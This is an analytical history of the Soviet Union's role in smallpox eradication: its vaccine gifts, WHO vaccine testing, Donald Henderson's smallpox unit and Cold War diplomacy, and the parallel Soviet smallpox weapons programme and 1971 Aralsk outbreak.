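Some recent writers give a much smaller Soviet total. Haynes and Li's *The US cooperated with the Soviets on smallpox*, which urges the United States and China to distribute COVID-19 vaccine together, quotes the global health scholar Peter Hotez as saying that the Soviet Union provided 450 million doses. The New Statesman gives the same number and dates the gifts to the mid-1960s.

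None of the WHO's totals for Soviet vaccine matches the figure of 450 million doses. If the mid-1960s date is right, the figure is plausible for part of the period, because Soviet bilateral gifts averaged about 117 million doses a year from 1961 to 1966. At that rate, 450 million would be slightly less than four years' supply. Or someone may have confused it with the 465 million doses that all donors gave through the WHO after 1966. Either way, it is far too low to be the Soviet total for the whole campaign.

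### One gift in 1958 and a yearly pledge in 1966

Manela writes that in 1958 the Soviet Union promised 25 million doses a year, but the WHO's records show a single gift of 25 million. Soviet laboratories delivered it in instalments between 1960 and 1964, which may have made it look like a yearly donation. *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966* also has only one Soviet entry in its list of donations, and a yearly gift would have had more.

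Venediktov made the yearly pledge after the budget vote of May 1966. Each year's amount equaled the whole gift of 1958, so the two are easy to confuse. The Soviet government later extended the pledge and kept giving vaccine every year until the campaign ended.

The WHO does not seem to have received the promised amount at first. All donors together gave it a total of 62 million doses from 1967 to 1969, less than the three-year total of 75 million that Venediktov had promised. Low demand may have been the reason, since many national campaigns were only starting and donors often waited for a request before making vaccine. By 1984 the Soviet Union had given the WHO 298 million doses, nearly twelve years' worth at the promised rate.

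### What was a dose worth?

The WHO recorded the 1958 gift at $285,000, or 1.14 cents a dose. It used the values donors reported, which varied widely. The Netherlands valued two million doses at $20,000 (1 cent each) in 1960, and Britain valued four million at $224,000 (5.6 cents each) in 1964. Later in the campaign, some donors reported values as high as 25.6 cents a dose.

| Price used | Cents per dose | Value of 25 million doses |
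|---|---|---|
| Dutch gift, 1960 | 1.0 | $250,000 |
| Soviet gift, 1958 | 1.14 | $285,000 |
| Estimated cost of production in industrialised countries, early 1970s | 3–4 | $750,000–$1,000,000 |
| British gift, 1964 | 5.6 | $1,400,000 |

The Soviet Union therefore gave 53 per cent of the doses that the WHO received between 1958 and 1966, but only 34 per cent of their recorded value. The same problem affects the accounts for later years. The 675 million to 950 million doses that the Soviet Union gave between 1967 and 1979 would be worth $20 million to $38 million at the estimated production costs. This range includes the American total of $25 million and is wider than the $18 million to $24 million that the recorded prices suggest.

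### Who received the vaccine?

India received far more Soviet vaccine than any other country. If it got 100 million doses in each year from 1961 to 1966, only about 100 million of the 700 million bilateral doses went to other countries. Afghanistan and Burma were the other main recipients. The official history also mentions smaller Asian countries and some African ones, but does not name them all. In 1967 the Soviet Union gave more than 75 million doses bilaterally, still mainly to India, Afghanistan and Burma.

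India's need explains the size of its share. In 1959 it had 422 million people, about a quarter of the population of all the endemic countries, and it could not make nearly enough vaccine for the national campaign it began in 1962. The official history is inconsistent about whether Soviet gifts filled the gap. According to its chapter on vaccine, the gifts met the yearly needs of India, Afghanistan and Burma, but according to its chapter on the years before 1967, India was desperately short of vaccine in 1963. The WHO's emergency appeal that year supports the second account.

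Afghanistan was the only main recipient that bordered the Soviet Union, and travellers from there were bringing in smallpox. Its population was only about ten million, so donating vaccine there to protect the Soviet border cost very little. Burma did not border the Soviet Union and had its last endemic cases in 1965, yet it was still receiving Soviet vaccine in 1967. Iran was the other neighbour from which smallpox reached the Soviet Union, but the official history does not name it among the recipients. It was an American ally, and its vaccination programme had American support.

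India, Afghanistan and Burma stayed out of the Cold War alliances, and the Soviet government was seeking closer ties with countries like them. Diplomacy seems to have influenced which governments received regular supplies, while need determined how much they got. One exception was Pakistan, an American ally, which received Soviet vaccine during an epidemic in 1958.

At the 1958 price, the vaccine for India cost about $1.1 million a year. The gifts brought the Soviet Union some goodwill. Delegates from India, Mali and Afghanistan thanked it at a WHO meeting in 1965, according to the New Statesman. But thanks at a meeting are weak evidence of lasting influence, and India and Afghanistan would have had good reason to accept the vaccine from anyone.

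The Soviet government had less control over the vaccine it gave to the WHO. From 1967 most of it went into a refrigerated store in Geneva, and WHO staff sent it out by air, usually within two or three days of a request. Between 1967 and 1979 the WHO supplied 361 million doses to about 70 countries and organisations.

| Largest recipients of vaccine through the WHO, 1967–79 | Doses (millions) |
|---|---|
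| Pakistan | 69.5 |
| Zaire | 40.8 |
| Bangladesh | 36.4 |
| Nepal | 25.1 |
| Ethiopia | 23.3 |

More than 60 per cent of the vaccine that donors gave the WHO in these years was Soviet, so much of it probably reached countries the Soviet Union would not have chosen itself. Pakistan also received large shipments directly from Iran, and the WHO counted these among its own supplies.

### How the WHO tested the vaccine

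The WHO required vaccine to be potent, stable in heat and reasonably clean. To measure potency, technicians put diluted vaccine on a membrane inside a fertilised hen's egg and counted the spots the virus produced. Each millilitre had to contain enough virus to make at least 100 million spots. Dried vaccine had to remain that strong after four weeks at 37°C. Most manufacturers grew the virus on the skin of live calves or sheep and could not make the vaccine sterile, so the WHO allowed up to 500 harmless bacteria per millilitre but no dangerous ones.

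Before 1967 the WHO tested only vaccine donated to the organisation itself. Its staff considered bilateral gifts a matter for the two governments concerned, so the WHO did not test the 700 million doses that the Soviet Union sent to other countries between 1961 and 1966.

In February 1967 Isao Arita of the Smallpox Eradication Unit sent questionnaires to 77 laboratories that made freeze-dried vaccine or planned to. Six were in the Soviet Union, and at most one of them replied. Of the 59 laboratories that answered, only 16 reported that their last three batches had all passed the heat test. Some laboratories tested potency only by vaccinating ten children and counting how many reacted.

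Independent tests gave worse results. A Dutch government laboratory in Bilthoven tested 35 batches that six manufacturers meant to supply to the programme, and 22 failed. The WHO concluded that no more than a tenth of the vaccine in use in endemic countries met its standards. The official history contains no explanation of this figure, which looks low given that 13 of the 35 batches passed.

If the estimate was roughly right, some of the Soviet vaccine in India must have been substandard, because India was getting most of its supply from the Soviet Union. But vaccine that failed the heat test could still work if people kept it cold. Brazil's vaccine often failed the test, but the country still eliminated smallpox because its health workers stored and transported the vaccine carefully.

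From 1967 the Bilthoven laboratory in the Netherlands and the Connaught laboratories in Toronto tested vaccine for the WHO from every source, including bilateral gifts. At first the heat test alone took a month. In 1969 Arita and the Bilthoven laboratory compared it with a quicker method on 139 batches, and every batch that stayed strong enough after an hour at 100°C also passed the longer test. Technicians could then approve most good batches without waiting four weeks. This and other changes cut the time needed to accept and ship a gift from 6–18 months to 6–8 weeks.

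### Problems with Soviet batches

A few Soviet batches failed the WHO's tests before 1971. WHO staff raised the matter privately, the laboratory reviewed its methods, and later batches regularly passed. The official history does not give the number of failures or their causes. "A few" may be an understatement, since Henderson and Ladnyi, who helped write the history, had good reason to avoid embarrassing the Soviet Union. Even a few failures were worrying because the country supplied so much of the vaccine.

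Other industrialised countries had similar trouble. Some American vaccine for jet injectors was too weak in the programme's early years, and several Swiss batches failed in 1972, as did some Canadian ones in 1974. Of all the batches the WHO tested, the share that passed rose from 36 per cent in 1967 to 94 per cent in 1973.

Soviet specialists also helped other countries improve their vaccine. In March 1968 the WHO brought together experts from the Soviet Union, the United States, Canada, Czechoslovakia and the Netherlands to write a production manual. In twelve days they met in Geneva, inspected the Moscow Research Institute for Viral Preparations and finished their draft at Wyeth Laboratories in Philadelphia. The Lister Institute in London, then the leader in freeze-dried vaccine, refused to let them visit, to protect its trade secrets, but let its head of vaccine production advise them.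 The manual described the simplest reliable way to make vaccine on animal skin, and the WHO sent it to any laboratory that wanted it.

### From Soviet vaccine to local production

The WHO encouraged only larger countries to make their own vaccine. A laboratory had to produce about 12.5 million doses a year to be worth the investment, and a country with fewer than ten million people needed only two or three million doses. The WHO and UNICEF provided equipment, and visiting specialists helped laboratories solve problems.

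The greatest change was in India, whose four laboratories made 21 million doses in 1967, 53 million in 1969 and 141 million in 1975. From the early 1970s the country relied less and less on Soviet gifts, and in 1975 and 1976 it donated vaccine to Bangladesh, Nepal and Sri Lanka. Burma had enough of its own vaccine by 1969, and Indonesia by 1970.

Efforts to produce vaccine in Africa had mixed results. Laboratories in Ethiopia, Rwanda and Zaire soon gave up, and Nigeria's produced only a few satisfactory batches. Guinea was too small to qualify for help, but its government persuaded the WHO's regional office to help anyway. Production there effectively stopped in 1971, when the WHO's technician left.

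Kenya did much better, although free vaccine from the Soviet Union and other donors threatened its vaccine sales. Its laboratory had sold vaccine to neighbouring countries since the 1930s, and they had no reason to keep paying when the WHO offered it free. The WHO solved this by giving Kenya the materials for all its freeze-dried vaccine, and in return Kenya donated part of its output to other African countries. Kenya made some 28 million doses between 1967 and 1977 and gave away more than half of them.

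The WHO still needed Soviet vaccine for countries that could not make their own, and for emergencies. In 1972, as smallpox spread through Iran, Iraq and Syria, the three countries asked for 17 million doses. When the epidemic reached Yugoslavia, the WHO sent all of the half million doses in its store. At times some national campaigns had only enough vaccine for another week or two, but none had to stop for lack of it. The WHO kept an adequate stock from 1974. At the end of the campaign it stored the remaining 100 million doses, some of them Soviet, in Geneva and Lausanne in case smallpox returned.

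## How did the WHO's smallpox unit work with both superpowers?

The WHO dealt with both superpowers on smallpox mainly through a small office in Geneva, the Smallpox Eradication Unit. Donald Henderson, the American who had planned the campaign in western and central Africa, ran it from 1966 to 1977. The Soviet government objected to his appointment but soon accepted him, and he took care over the next decade to give it no reason to object again.

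### Ten people in four rooms

For most of the campaign the unit had four medical officers, an administrative officer, a technical officer and four secretaries. *The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1967-1980* reports that senior WHO officials thought even this was too many. They had expected the unit to do little more than check that each country had enough supplies for mass vaccination. The WHO refused requests for more staff, partly because member states wanted to keep headquarters small.

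Two American professors, Gordon Meiklejohn and Paul Wehrle, also helped the unit. Each spent a sabbatical year in Geneva and returned for four to six weeks every year afterwards. In 1970 the WHO let the unit add three doctors as a mobile emergency team. One went to Ethiopia and two to West Pakistan, and the campaigns there needed them so badly that they never returned to the unit.

The staff tried to answer every message from the field within 48 hours. They also sent out vaccine and needles, published a report on the disease every two or three weeks, looked for recruits and asked governments for money. Most of the professional staff spent 50 to 70 per cent of their time travelling. According to the official history, which three former heads of the unit helped write, a larger staff would almost certainly have ended smallpox sooner.

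Isao Arita, a Japanese doctor who had advised Liberia on smallpox for the WHO, joined the unit in 1965 and succeeded Henderson as chief in 1977. Soviet doctors seem to have held another of the medical posts for nearly twenty years. The history's staff list does not give nationalities, but Georgii Nikolaevskij, Anatolii Slepushkin, Alexander Gromyko and Lev Khodakevich held positions in the unit one after another between 1967 and 1986.

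The WHO never had more than 150 professional staff working on smallpox in any year, including those in Geneva. Manela found that most of the medical and operational officers were on loan from their governments or hired directly by the programme, and few came from the WHO's existing staff. The officers included Russians, Czechs, Swiss, Egyptians, Indians and Pakistanis. *Donald Ainslie (D. A.) Henderson, MD, MPH (1928–2016) Smallpox Eradication* (2017), an admiring obituary, counts more than 700 people from 73 countries over the whole campaign, including more than 150 from the CDC.

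### Raška, Ladnyi and the regional offices

The unit belonged to the Division of Communicable Diseases under Karel Raška, the Czechoslovak epidemiologist who had persuaded Candau to create the unit. Henderson therefore reported to a man from a country allied with the Soviet Union. Raška was an early champion of disease surveillance, and he supported the smallpox programme until he left the division in early 1970. That year the Czechoslovak authorities removed him as head of his institute in Prague.

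The unit had little contact with the WHO's leadership. Its staff seldom met the Director-General until Halfdan Mahler succeeded Candau in 1973, and they rarely dealt with the assistant director-general who oversaw their work until Ivan Ladnyi took that post in 1976. The unit's American chief therefore had a Soviet superior for the last part of the campaign. This distance from the leadership let the unit change its policies quickly, but made it harder to persuade regional directors, governments and donors to help.

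The regional offices were the most persistent problem. To find out how a national campaign was going, the unit had to write to the regional office, where an adviser drafted a new letter for a superior to sign. That letter went to the WHO's representative in the country, who asked the health ministry or the local smallpox adviser. The answer came back by the same route, usually after several months, if it came at all.

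Henderson's staff exchanged copies of letters and telex messages directly with the field, while the originals went through the regional office as the rules required. When Uganda ran short of vaccine, the official route was taking eight or nine weeks, but the unit dealt with the shortage in days. According to the obituary, Henderson described one regional office as "unable to function as a good post office" and paid for the copies himself.

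Regional offices also hired most of the field staff. The unit once spent months recruiting a well-qualified candidate, but a regional office then assigned him to a different programme. Henderson had to ask regional directors to let their staff attend even the annual meeting of smallpox advisers. The directors usually agreed if headquarters paid for the travel.

Raška had no more power over the regions than Henderson did. In August 1966, days before Brazil was due to launch a new campaign, Hector Acuña, the WHO regional office's representative there, warned Raška that the Brazilian states lacked the money and administrators for mass vaccination. Raška suggested separate plans for the central and state governments, citing Pakistan as a precedent. Acuña replied that he could not possibly propose this to the central government and that comparing Brazil with Pakistan would be diplomatically dangerous.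 Bhattacharya and Campani, who found the letters, report that Brazil accepted only three medical officers and a statistician from the regional office in 1967.

The unit sometimes acted without formal authority. When Henderson wanted to test every country's vaccine, Candau told him that the WHO had never approved a product and could do nothing if a government refused to make a better one. Henderson's staff tested the vaccines anyway and told governments that the unit could not support a campaign that used bad vaccine.

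### How Henderson got the job

In *Smallpox--the Death of a Disease*, a talk about his memoir, Henderson (2009) said that his superiors forced him to take the post. In his account, Candau was furious about the budget vote of May 1966 and thought American support for eradication had decided it. Candau wanted an American in charge so that people would blame the United States when the campaign failed. The US Surgeon General then called Henderson to Washington and told him he was going to Geneva.

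Henderson protested that the Public Health Service discussed career options with its officers and did not simply order them to move. "That's your career option," the Surgeon General replied, and said he could resign if he did not want it. Henderson expected to be home in about 18 months, but he stayed for eleven years after taking over the unit in October 1966.

A review of the memoir in *Issues in Science and Technology* repeats this version and calls him "the sacrificial lamb". The interview *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013) gives a milder version, in which Candau simply decided that an American should direct the programme.

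Manela doubts that Henderson was so reluctant. He writes in a footnote that other evidence suggests Henderson "wanted the appointment and maneuvered adroitly for it". He cites a 2006 interview with David Sencer, CDC's former director, and two messages from the US mission in Geneva, sent in November and December 1965. Manela says that senior WHO officials began insisting on Henderson in autumn 1965, at least five months before the budget vote.

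If so, anger about the vote cannot be the original reason for choosing him. It is also an odd reason, since the budget that passed was Candau's own and the United States had tried to reduce it. Candau may still have wanted the Americans to share the blame for a failure. Manela thinks WHO leaders had decided in 1965 that if President Johnson wanted to eradicate smallpox, his government should lead the work and pay for it.

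The evidence that Henderson sought the job is harder to judge. Sencer was remembering events from forty years earlier, and Manela quotes neither him nor the messages. The two accounts are also compatible, because Henderson could have made his interest known and later received a formal order. In any case, WHO officials had good reason to ask for him, because he had just helped them write the ten-year plan and was about to run the largest foreign-supported smallpox programme.

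### Venediktov's assurance

Soviet officials protested that eradication had been their country's idea and that a Russian should lead it. Henderson could not ignore them, because he depended on Soviet vaccine. At the World Health Assembly of May 1967, he asked Dmitry Venediktov, a deputy health minister who headed the Soviet delegation, for the donations to continue. Venediktov was 37, a year younger than Henderson.

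Henderson was nervous about the meeting, and Venediktov's answer startled him. "We have checked you out," Venediktov said, adding that the Soviet side now considered Henderson honest and a good scientist. Venediktov believed Henderson's only aim was to eradicate smallpox, and promised him full support.

The only account of this conversation is Henderson's, in *Smallpox eradication: a cold war victory* (1998). Nobody seems to have published Venediktov's version or found out what the checking involved. But the Soviet government did what Henderson said it had promised. It kept giving vaccine every year, and by late July 1967 he had visited Moscow and written a report on his discussions there.

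The obituary gives a different account of how that kind of visit came about. In it, Viktor Zhdanov enjoyed a grilled steak at the Hendersons' house in Geneva and invited his host to Moscow to discuss poor vaccine and recruiting staff. The obituary calls Zhdanov the Soviet representative to the Assembly, but he had left the health ministry several years earlier and Venediktov was leading the delegation, so the obituary may have confused the two men.

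### Keeping both governments on side

Henderson was careful to credit the Soviet Union with starting the programme. He gave up nothing by doing so, and it acknowledged the point on which Soviet officials had based their objection to him. He was still doing it long after the Soviet Union dissolved. In the interview with Klepac, he began the programme's history with Zhdanov's proposal and mentioned the quotation from Jefferson.

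He also kept complaints private, including when Soviet vaccine failed the WHO's tests. In a confidential memorandum of October 1968, which Manela found in the WHO's archive, he called relations with the Soviets "most satisfactory". He wrote that problems would be "resolved quietly and effectively" with time and persistence, and that WHO staff should not discuss them openly.

Manela describes this as an instruction to colleagues, but Henderson addressed the memorandum to his superior, Raška, the director of communicable diseases. Two months earlier, Soviet troops had led an invasion of Raška's country, Czechoslovakia. Manela does not say whether either man mentioned the invasion. Henderson's approach evidently survived a crisis that could have made cooperation much harder, but the approach also makes it hard for historians to tell how serious the vaccine problems were.

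Before each Assembly, Henderson met the American and Soviet delegations and told them how the campaign was going. He relied on them to keep smallpox on the agenda, which gave him a chance to describe the remaining problems in front of all the member states and shame the delegates of countries that were making too little progress. He had few other ways to put pressure on those countries.

He also asked American and Soviet diplomats in endemic countries to press uncooperative health officials. Some of these officials worked for national governments, but others were his own colleagues in the WHO's regional offices. Asking governments to put pressure on WHO staff was irregular, and it shows how little he could achieve through the organisation's ordinary procedures.

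Soviet diplomats were especially useful in countries that were hostile to the United States. VOA's *D.A. Henderson Led Global Smallpox Eradication Campaign* (2009) quotes Henderson as saying of Somalia, which was concealing cases, that "we got our reports from the Russian embassy." Somalia was a Soviet ally until late 1977, so the embassy could probably learn about cases more easily than the WHO could. The embassy provided information, but this does not show that Soviet pressure changed the Somali government's behaviour. Manela gives no specific case in which either country's diplomats changed how a government behaved.

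Henderson also worked with Venediktov and other Soviet officials to vet Russian candidates for jobs in the programme. Many of the WHO's early smallpox workers had performed poorly. Some had transferred from failing projects or had proved unsuitable for other work, and the WHO later moved the less industrious ones elsewhere or let their contracts expire. By vetting Soviet candidates beforehand, Henderson could avoid having to send one home, which might have offended a government whose help he needed.

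### Specimens for Atlanta and Moscow

The unit also divided the laboratory work between the two countries. When doctors in the field were unsure whether a patient had smallpox, they sent material from the rash to Geneva in a WHO kit.

Each week the unit sent the specimens on by air, alternating between CDC in Atlanta and the Moscow Research Institute for Viral Preparations. The laboratories reported their results to Geneva by telex or telephone, and the unit passed them on to the health authorities concerned. According to the official history, the unit alternated to avoid overloading either laboratory. This also had a diplomatic advantage, since each superpower depended on the other's scientists for about half of the diagnoses.

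The Geneva office handled specimens casually by later standards. A secretary, Celia Sands, opened the outer packages at an ordinary desk in an open room. Some countries sent specimens in envelopes or small boxes that were only partly sealed. Everyone in the unit was revaccinated every year, and even laboratories took few other precautions at the time. Nobody in the office caught smallpox, and the unit lost no specimens in transit.

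This exchange required some trust, but suspicion remained. In *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks*, Sandakhchiev describes Moscow and Atlanta as the main research centres behind the campaign. He writes that while the two governments collaborated, they strongly suspected each other of being willing to misuse such research for biological weapons. Sandakhchiev directed Vector, a Soviet and later Russian virus laboratory in Siberia, so he knew the Soviet side well.

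### The Solzhenitsyn quotation

Henderson remembered only one occasion when the Cold War interfered with the programme. In the final years, when the last cases were hard to find, a Swedish doctor working as a consultant sent the staff a passage from Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's novel *The First Circle* (1968) about the "final inch", the last and most important part of any scientific task. The staff liked the phrase and used it constantly while they searched for cases in Ethiopia and Somalia.

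Solzhenitsyn was also the Soviet Union's best-known dissident, and the government had expelled him in 1974. His novel is about imprisoned scientists who work for Stalin's regime in exchange for better living conditions, which Manela suggests was an uncomfortable subject for Soviet epidemiologists. The programme's final report had a Soviet co-author, Ladnyi, who insisted that it mention neither Solzhenitsyn nor the quotation, and the others gave way. Manela does not identify the report, but it was probably the official history.

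In his 1998 article, Henderson called this "the only real failure in a highly satisfactory collaboration". The concession was small, and Ladnyi may have had little choice, because he could have got into serious trouble at home for putting his name to a book that quoted Solzhenitsyn. But it shows that political considerations affected the book's contents. Bhattacharya and Campani criticize the official history more broadly, calling it "in essence, a diplomatic exercise" and arguing that its authors used the WHO's archives selectively and negotiated the text with the governments it describes. The Solzhenitsyn episode supports the second claim, at least for one author's government.

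### How neutral was the unit?

The WHO's constitution forbids its staff to seek or accept instructions from any government. Yet Henderson remained on loan from CDC for all eleven years, and the US government paid his salary. Loans were common in the programme, but Henderson was its chief, and the United States had a strong interest in its outcome.

The unit also took many of its methods from the United States. In July 1967 it issued a handbook for field staff, adapted from the manual for the American programme in western and central Africa, that covered subjects from diagnosis to transport. Until 1974 the only specialised training course was the CDC's in Atlanta, although few WHO staff attended it. Soviet officials would therefore have had some grounds for thinking that the Americans had taken over their idea.

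However, Manela gives no example of Henderson favouring American interests over Soviet ones, and his loyalty seems to have been to eradication. When developing countries outvoted the United States in May 1966 and gave the smallpox programme its full budget, American diplomats were dismayed, but Henderson, who was still at CDC, was pleased.

The Soviet government also had ways to check Henderson's neutrality. It apparently had a doctor in the unit from 1967, who could see how Henderson ran it, and the Moscow laboratory received half of the specimens. From 1976 Ladnyi was Henderson's superior. Both superpowers had people they trusted in the unit, and that may have reassured them more than a chief from a neutral country would have.

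Manela concludes that the relationship was "more fraught and fragile" than Henderson's account suggests. He does not list the incidents he has in mind, but the 1968 memorandum supports him. In it, Henderson warned colleagues against straining the relationship, which he would not have needed to do if he had thought it was secure. Much of the other evidence comes from Henderson, who co-wrote the official history and told the story in articles, talks and interviews for decades. He wanted people to see the programme as a model of cooperation, so he had reason to leave out the disputes.

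In countries where smallpox was endemic, a health minister whom both the American and Soviet embassies were pressing to do more might not have seen the unit as neutral. But these governments could resist. In their review of earlier research, Bhattacharya and Campani note that foreign smallpox workers struggled to dictate terms to India's central and state governments, which kept firm control of vaccination and the searches for cases.

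## What smallpox weapons work did the Soviet Union do during the campaign?

While Donald Henderson was relying on Soviet vaccine, the Soviet military was trying to turn smallpox into a weapon. This work probably began in the 1960s and continued after the last natural case. American and British officials learned the details only after 1989, mostly from defectors, and the press first reported the smallpox work in 1998.

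### Eradication and weapons side by side

The Soviet Union started its biological weapons programme in 1928, thirty years before Viktor Zhdanov proposed eradication. In 1952 it reopened a test site on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea, and in 1954 the defence ministry took over an institute at Zagorsk, near Moscow. *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan* (Tucker and Zilinskas, 2002) reports that scientists at Zagorsk first worked on improving smallpox vaccination. In the 1960s they received orders to develop weapons from viruses, including variola, the smallpox virus.

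| Date | Smallpox eradication | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1958–59 | Zhdanov proposes eradication and the World Health Assembly adopts it | The Zagorsk institute studies smallpox vaccination |
| 1960s | The Soviet Union gives India and other countries hundreds of millions of doses of vaccine | The Zagorsk institute starts work on smallpox as a weapon |
| 1967 | The Intensified Programme begins | Soviet leaders secretly order preparations for chemical and biological warfare |
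| November 1969 | Nearly all of western and central Africa is free of smallpox | President Nixon ends the American weapons programme |
| 1971 | Brazil has its last cases | Smallpox breaks out in Aralsk; Soviet leaders approve a much larger weapons programme |
| April 1972 | Smallpox is spreading again in Bangladesh | Both superpowers sign the Biological Weapons Convention |
| 1973–75 | Health workers end smallpox in Asia | Zhdanov chairs a secret scientific council; the Convention comes into force |
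| 1977–80 | Somalia has the last natural case and the Assembly declares eradication | The Soviet programme continues in breach of the Convention |
| 1989–92 | Only two declared collections of the virus remain | Two senior scientists defect and President Yeltsin admits the programme existed |

The secret order of August 1967 came three months after Dmitry Venediktov promised Henderson full Soviet support. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) takes its account of the order from the American analyst Raymond Garthoff, who found a reference to it in an index to closed Communist Party files but could not obtain the text. He believed Soviet leaders were responding to what they saw as a large and successful American programme.

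In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, a statement to Congress, Leitenberg (2014) says that the United States had worked on biological weapons since 1943 and that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 had an American forerunner. He describes the American work only in general terms and does not mention smallpox, so his comparison is good evidence that Soviet scientists followed American research, but not that the Americans had tried to make a smallpox weapon.

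### The Convention and its missing inspections

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, and it destroyed its stocks over the next three years. Britain proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. The two governments removed the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspection.

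The resulting Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972 and in force from March 1975, prohibited countries from developing, producing or keeping biological weapons. Before then, the main restriction was the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned using such weapons but not having them. As Tucker and Zilinskas point out, the Soviet weapons programme did not break international law in the 1960s. It did from 1975, but nobody had the right to inspect it.

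The Communist Party's Central Committee approved an expansion of the weapons programme at the end of 1971, about four months before the Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an organisation that presented itself as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. By the late 1980s about 60,000 people worked in the programme. Alibek (1998), in *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*, told Congress that more than half of them worked for Biopreparat.

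### Why the programme grew after the Americans stopped

Zilinskas credits the expansion mostly to two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov was a biochemist who advised the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. He feared that Soviet biology was falling far behind the West and found that leaders would pay for weapons more readily than for medicines. General Yefim Smirnov had directed the military's biological weapons work since the 1950s and wanted to save it from colleagues who thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless.

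Many Soviet officials also seem to have disbelieved Nixon. Former weapons scientists told Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg that they had to attend briefings where the KGB, the Soviet security service, said the American programme was continuing in secret. American intelligence had encouraged this belief through a double agent working for the FBI and the US Army, who told the Soviets after November 1969 that the programme had not ended. The White House discovered the operation in 1971 and stopped it.

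It is uncertain how much harm the deception did. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history, according to which the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not influenced the decision to violate the Convention. He relied on interviews with former officials and on Central Committee papers in which nobody mentions the deception. But those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about a decision made in 1971.

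None of these explanations is specific to smallpox. The military had begun its smallpox work earlier, when both superpowers had biological weapons programmes and the disease was still common.

### The outbreak at Aralsk

In August 1971 a scientist who had been studying fish in the Aral Sea returned by boat to Aralsk, a port in Soviet Kazakhstan. She had smallpox and passed it to her brother. Ten people caught the disease by October, and three died. The authorities imposed a quarantine and vaccinated the city's population, which ended the outbreak.

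International rules required the Soviet government to report these cases to the WHO, but it did not. The outside world learned the details in 2002, after Bakyt Atshabar, who directed a Kazakh infectious disease research centre, gave Tucker and Zilinskas a copy of the secret official report.

Kazakh health officials proposed two explanations in their report. The scientist might have caught smallpox when she went ashore at one of three ports, or the virus might have come overland from Afghanistan, which still had the disease. Atshabar finds the Afghan route implausible because travellers would have had to cross Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, neither of which reported any cases. But the Soviet authorities kept the Aralsk outbreak secret for three decades, so the lack of reports from those republics does not prove that they had no cases.

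Atshabar thinks the virus more likely came from a weapons test on Vozrozhdeniye Island. RFE/RL (2002) reported that the research boat had strayed too close to the island's southern end. Alan Zelicoff, an American physician who interviewed survivors and analysed the report, also concluded that a test had caused the outbreak. This view has some support from General Pyotr Burgasov, a former Soviet deputy health minister. Orent (2002) connected Zelicoff's findings with Burgasov's account of smallpox testing on the island.

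Some scientists and health officials were openly sceptical when Zelicoff presented his analysis to them in June 2002, according to Associated Press' *Research suggests smallpox killed three in Russia*. Tucker and Zilinskas call a link with the weapons programme "likely" in their introduction to the report, but in the summary they published with it, *Release of a Secret Soviet Smallpox Report* (2002), they write only that the outbreak "may have originated" in a test.

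A weapons test is the most likely explanation for the outbreak, because the boat passed a site where the military was testing biological weapons and the Soviet Union had not recorded an imported outbreak for ten years. But nobody has published a record of such a test. The secrecy does not prove there was one, since Soviet officials often concealed ordinary epidemics to protect the country's image.

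Accounts of the outbreak also differ on its date and the numbers of cases and deaths. In 2016 Zilinskas dated it to 1972 and counted 12 cases and five deaths. The figures of ten cases and three deaths are more reliable because they come from a secret report by the officials who dealt with the outbreak, who had less reason to play it down in secret.

Whatever the outbreak's origin, the Soviet Union had concealed it, as Iran, Iraq and Somalia concealed theirs in the same decade.

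### How good is the evidence for a smallpox weapon?

The Soviet Union almost certainly had a large and illegal biological weapons programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it. Politburo papers show that Mikhail Gorbachev knew about it while he was denying its existence to American and British leaders. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted that the programme had continued until March of that year.

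The fullest history is *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), which Leitenberg and Zilinskas based on interviews with Soviet scientists and managers, Central Committee papers, and declassified American and British documents. Its main weakness is that most of the witnesses came from Biopreparat. Zilinskas writes that no military officer who ran the programme has discussed it except to deny it or claim it was defensive, and that even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about top-level decisions. This weakness matters a great deal for smallpox because the weapons work during the eradication campaign took place mainly at the military institute in Zagorsk.

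Ken Alibek is the most important witness on smallpox. Born Kanatjan Alibekov, he was the first deputy director of Biopreparat and defected to the United States in 1992. He told Congress that he had developed biological weapons for nearly twenty years, so he must have started in the early or mid-1970s. He could speak from experience about the 1980s, but not about the orders given to Zagorsk in the 1960s or events at Aralsk. Tucker and Zilinskas cite his memoir for the Zagorsk orders, so their account of those orders depends on what he heard from others.

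His best-known claim, reported by the anthropologist Wendy Orent (1999), is that the Zagorsk institute had orders to keep "never less than 20 tons" of smallpox virus. Some American intelligence officials doubted parts of his testimony, which had grown since his first interviews. Others believed his account of smallpox because he knew so much technical detail and they had other evidence that agreed with it.

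Some of that evidence did not depend on Alibek. Frank Malinoski, an American virologist, visited Vector, a Biopreparat laboratory in Siberia, in January 1991, more than a year before Alibek defected. He reported that the scientists there were working with the smallpox virus. His report is good evidence that the Soviet Union was studying the virus outside the collection it had declared to the WHO. A former intelligence officer also said that a Soviet general had called smallpox the military's most important strategic weapon, but this remark is second-hand, and the officer would not let Orent use his name.

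Neither report confirms the figure of 20 tons. An order to keep a certain amount does not prove that the institute had it, and no foreign inspector has been able to check. When Leitenberg testified in 2014, Russia's three main military biological laboratories were still closed to outsiders. He found no evidence for reports that the Soviet Union had put biological weapons on intercontinental missiles. Without such missiles, its weapons could have reached Europe and China but no part of the United States except Alaska.

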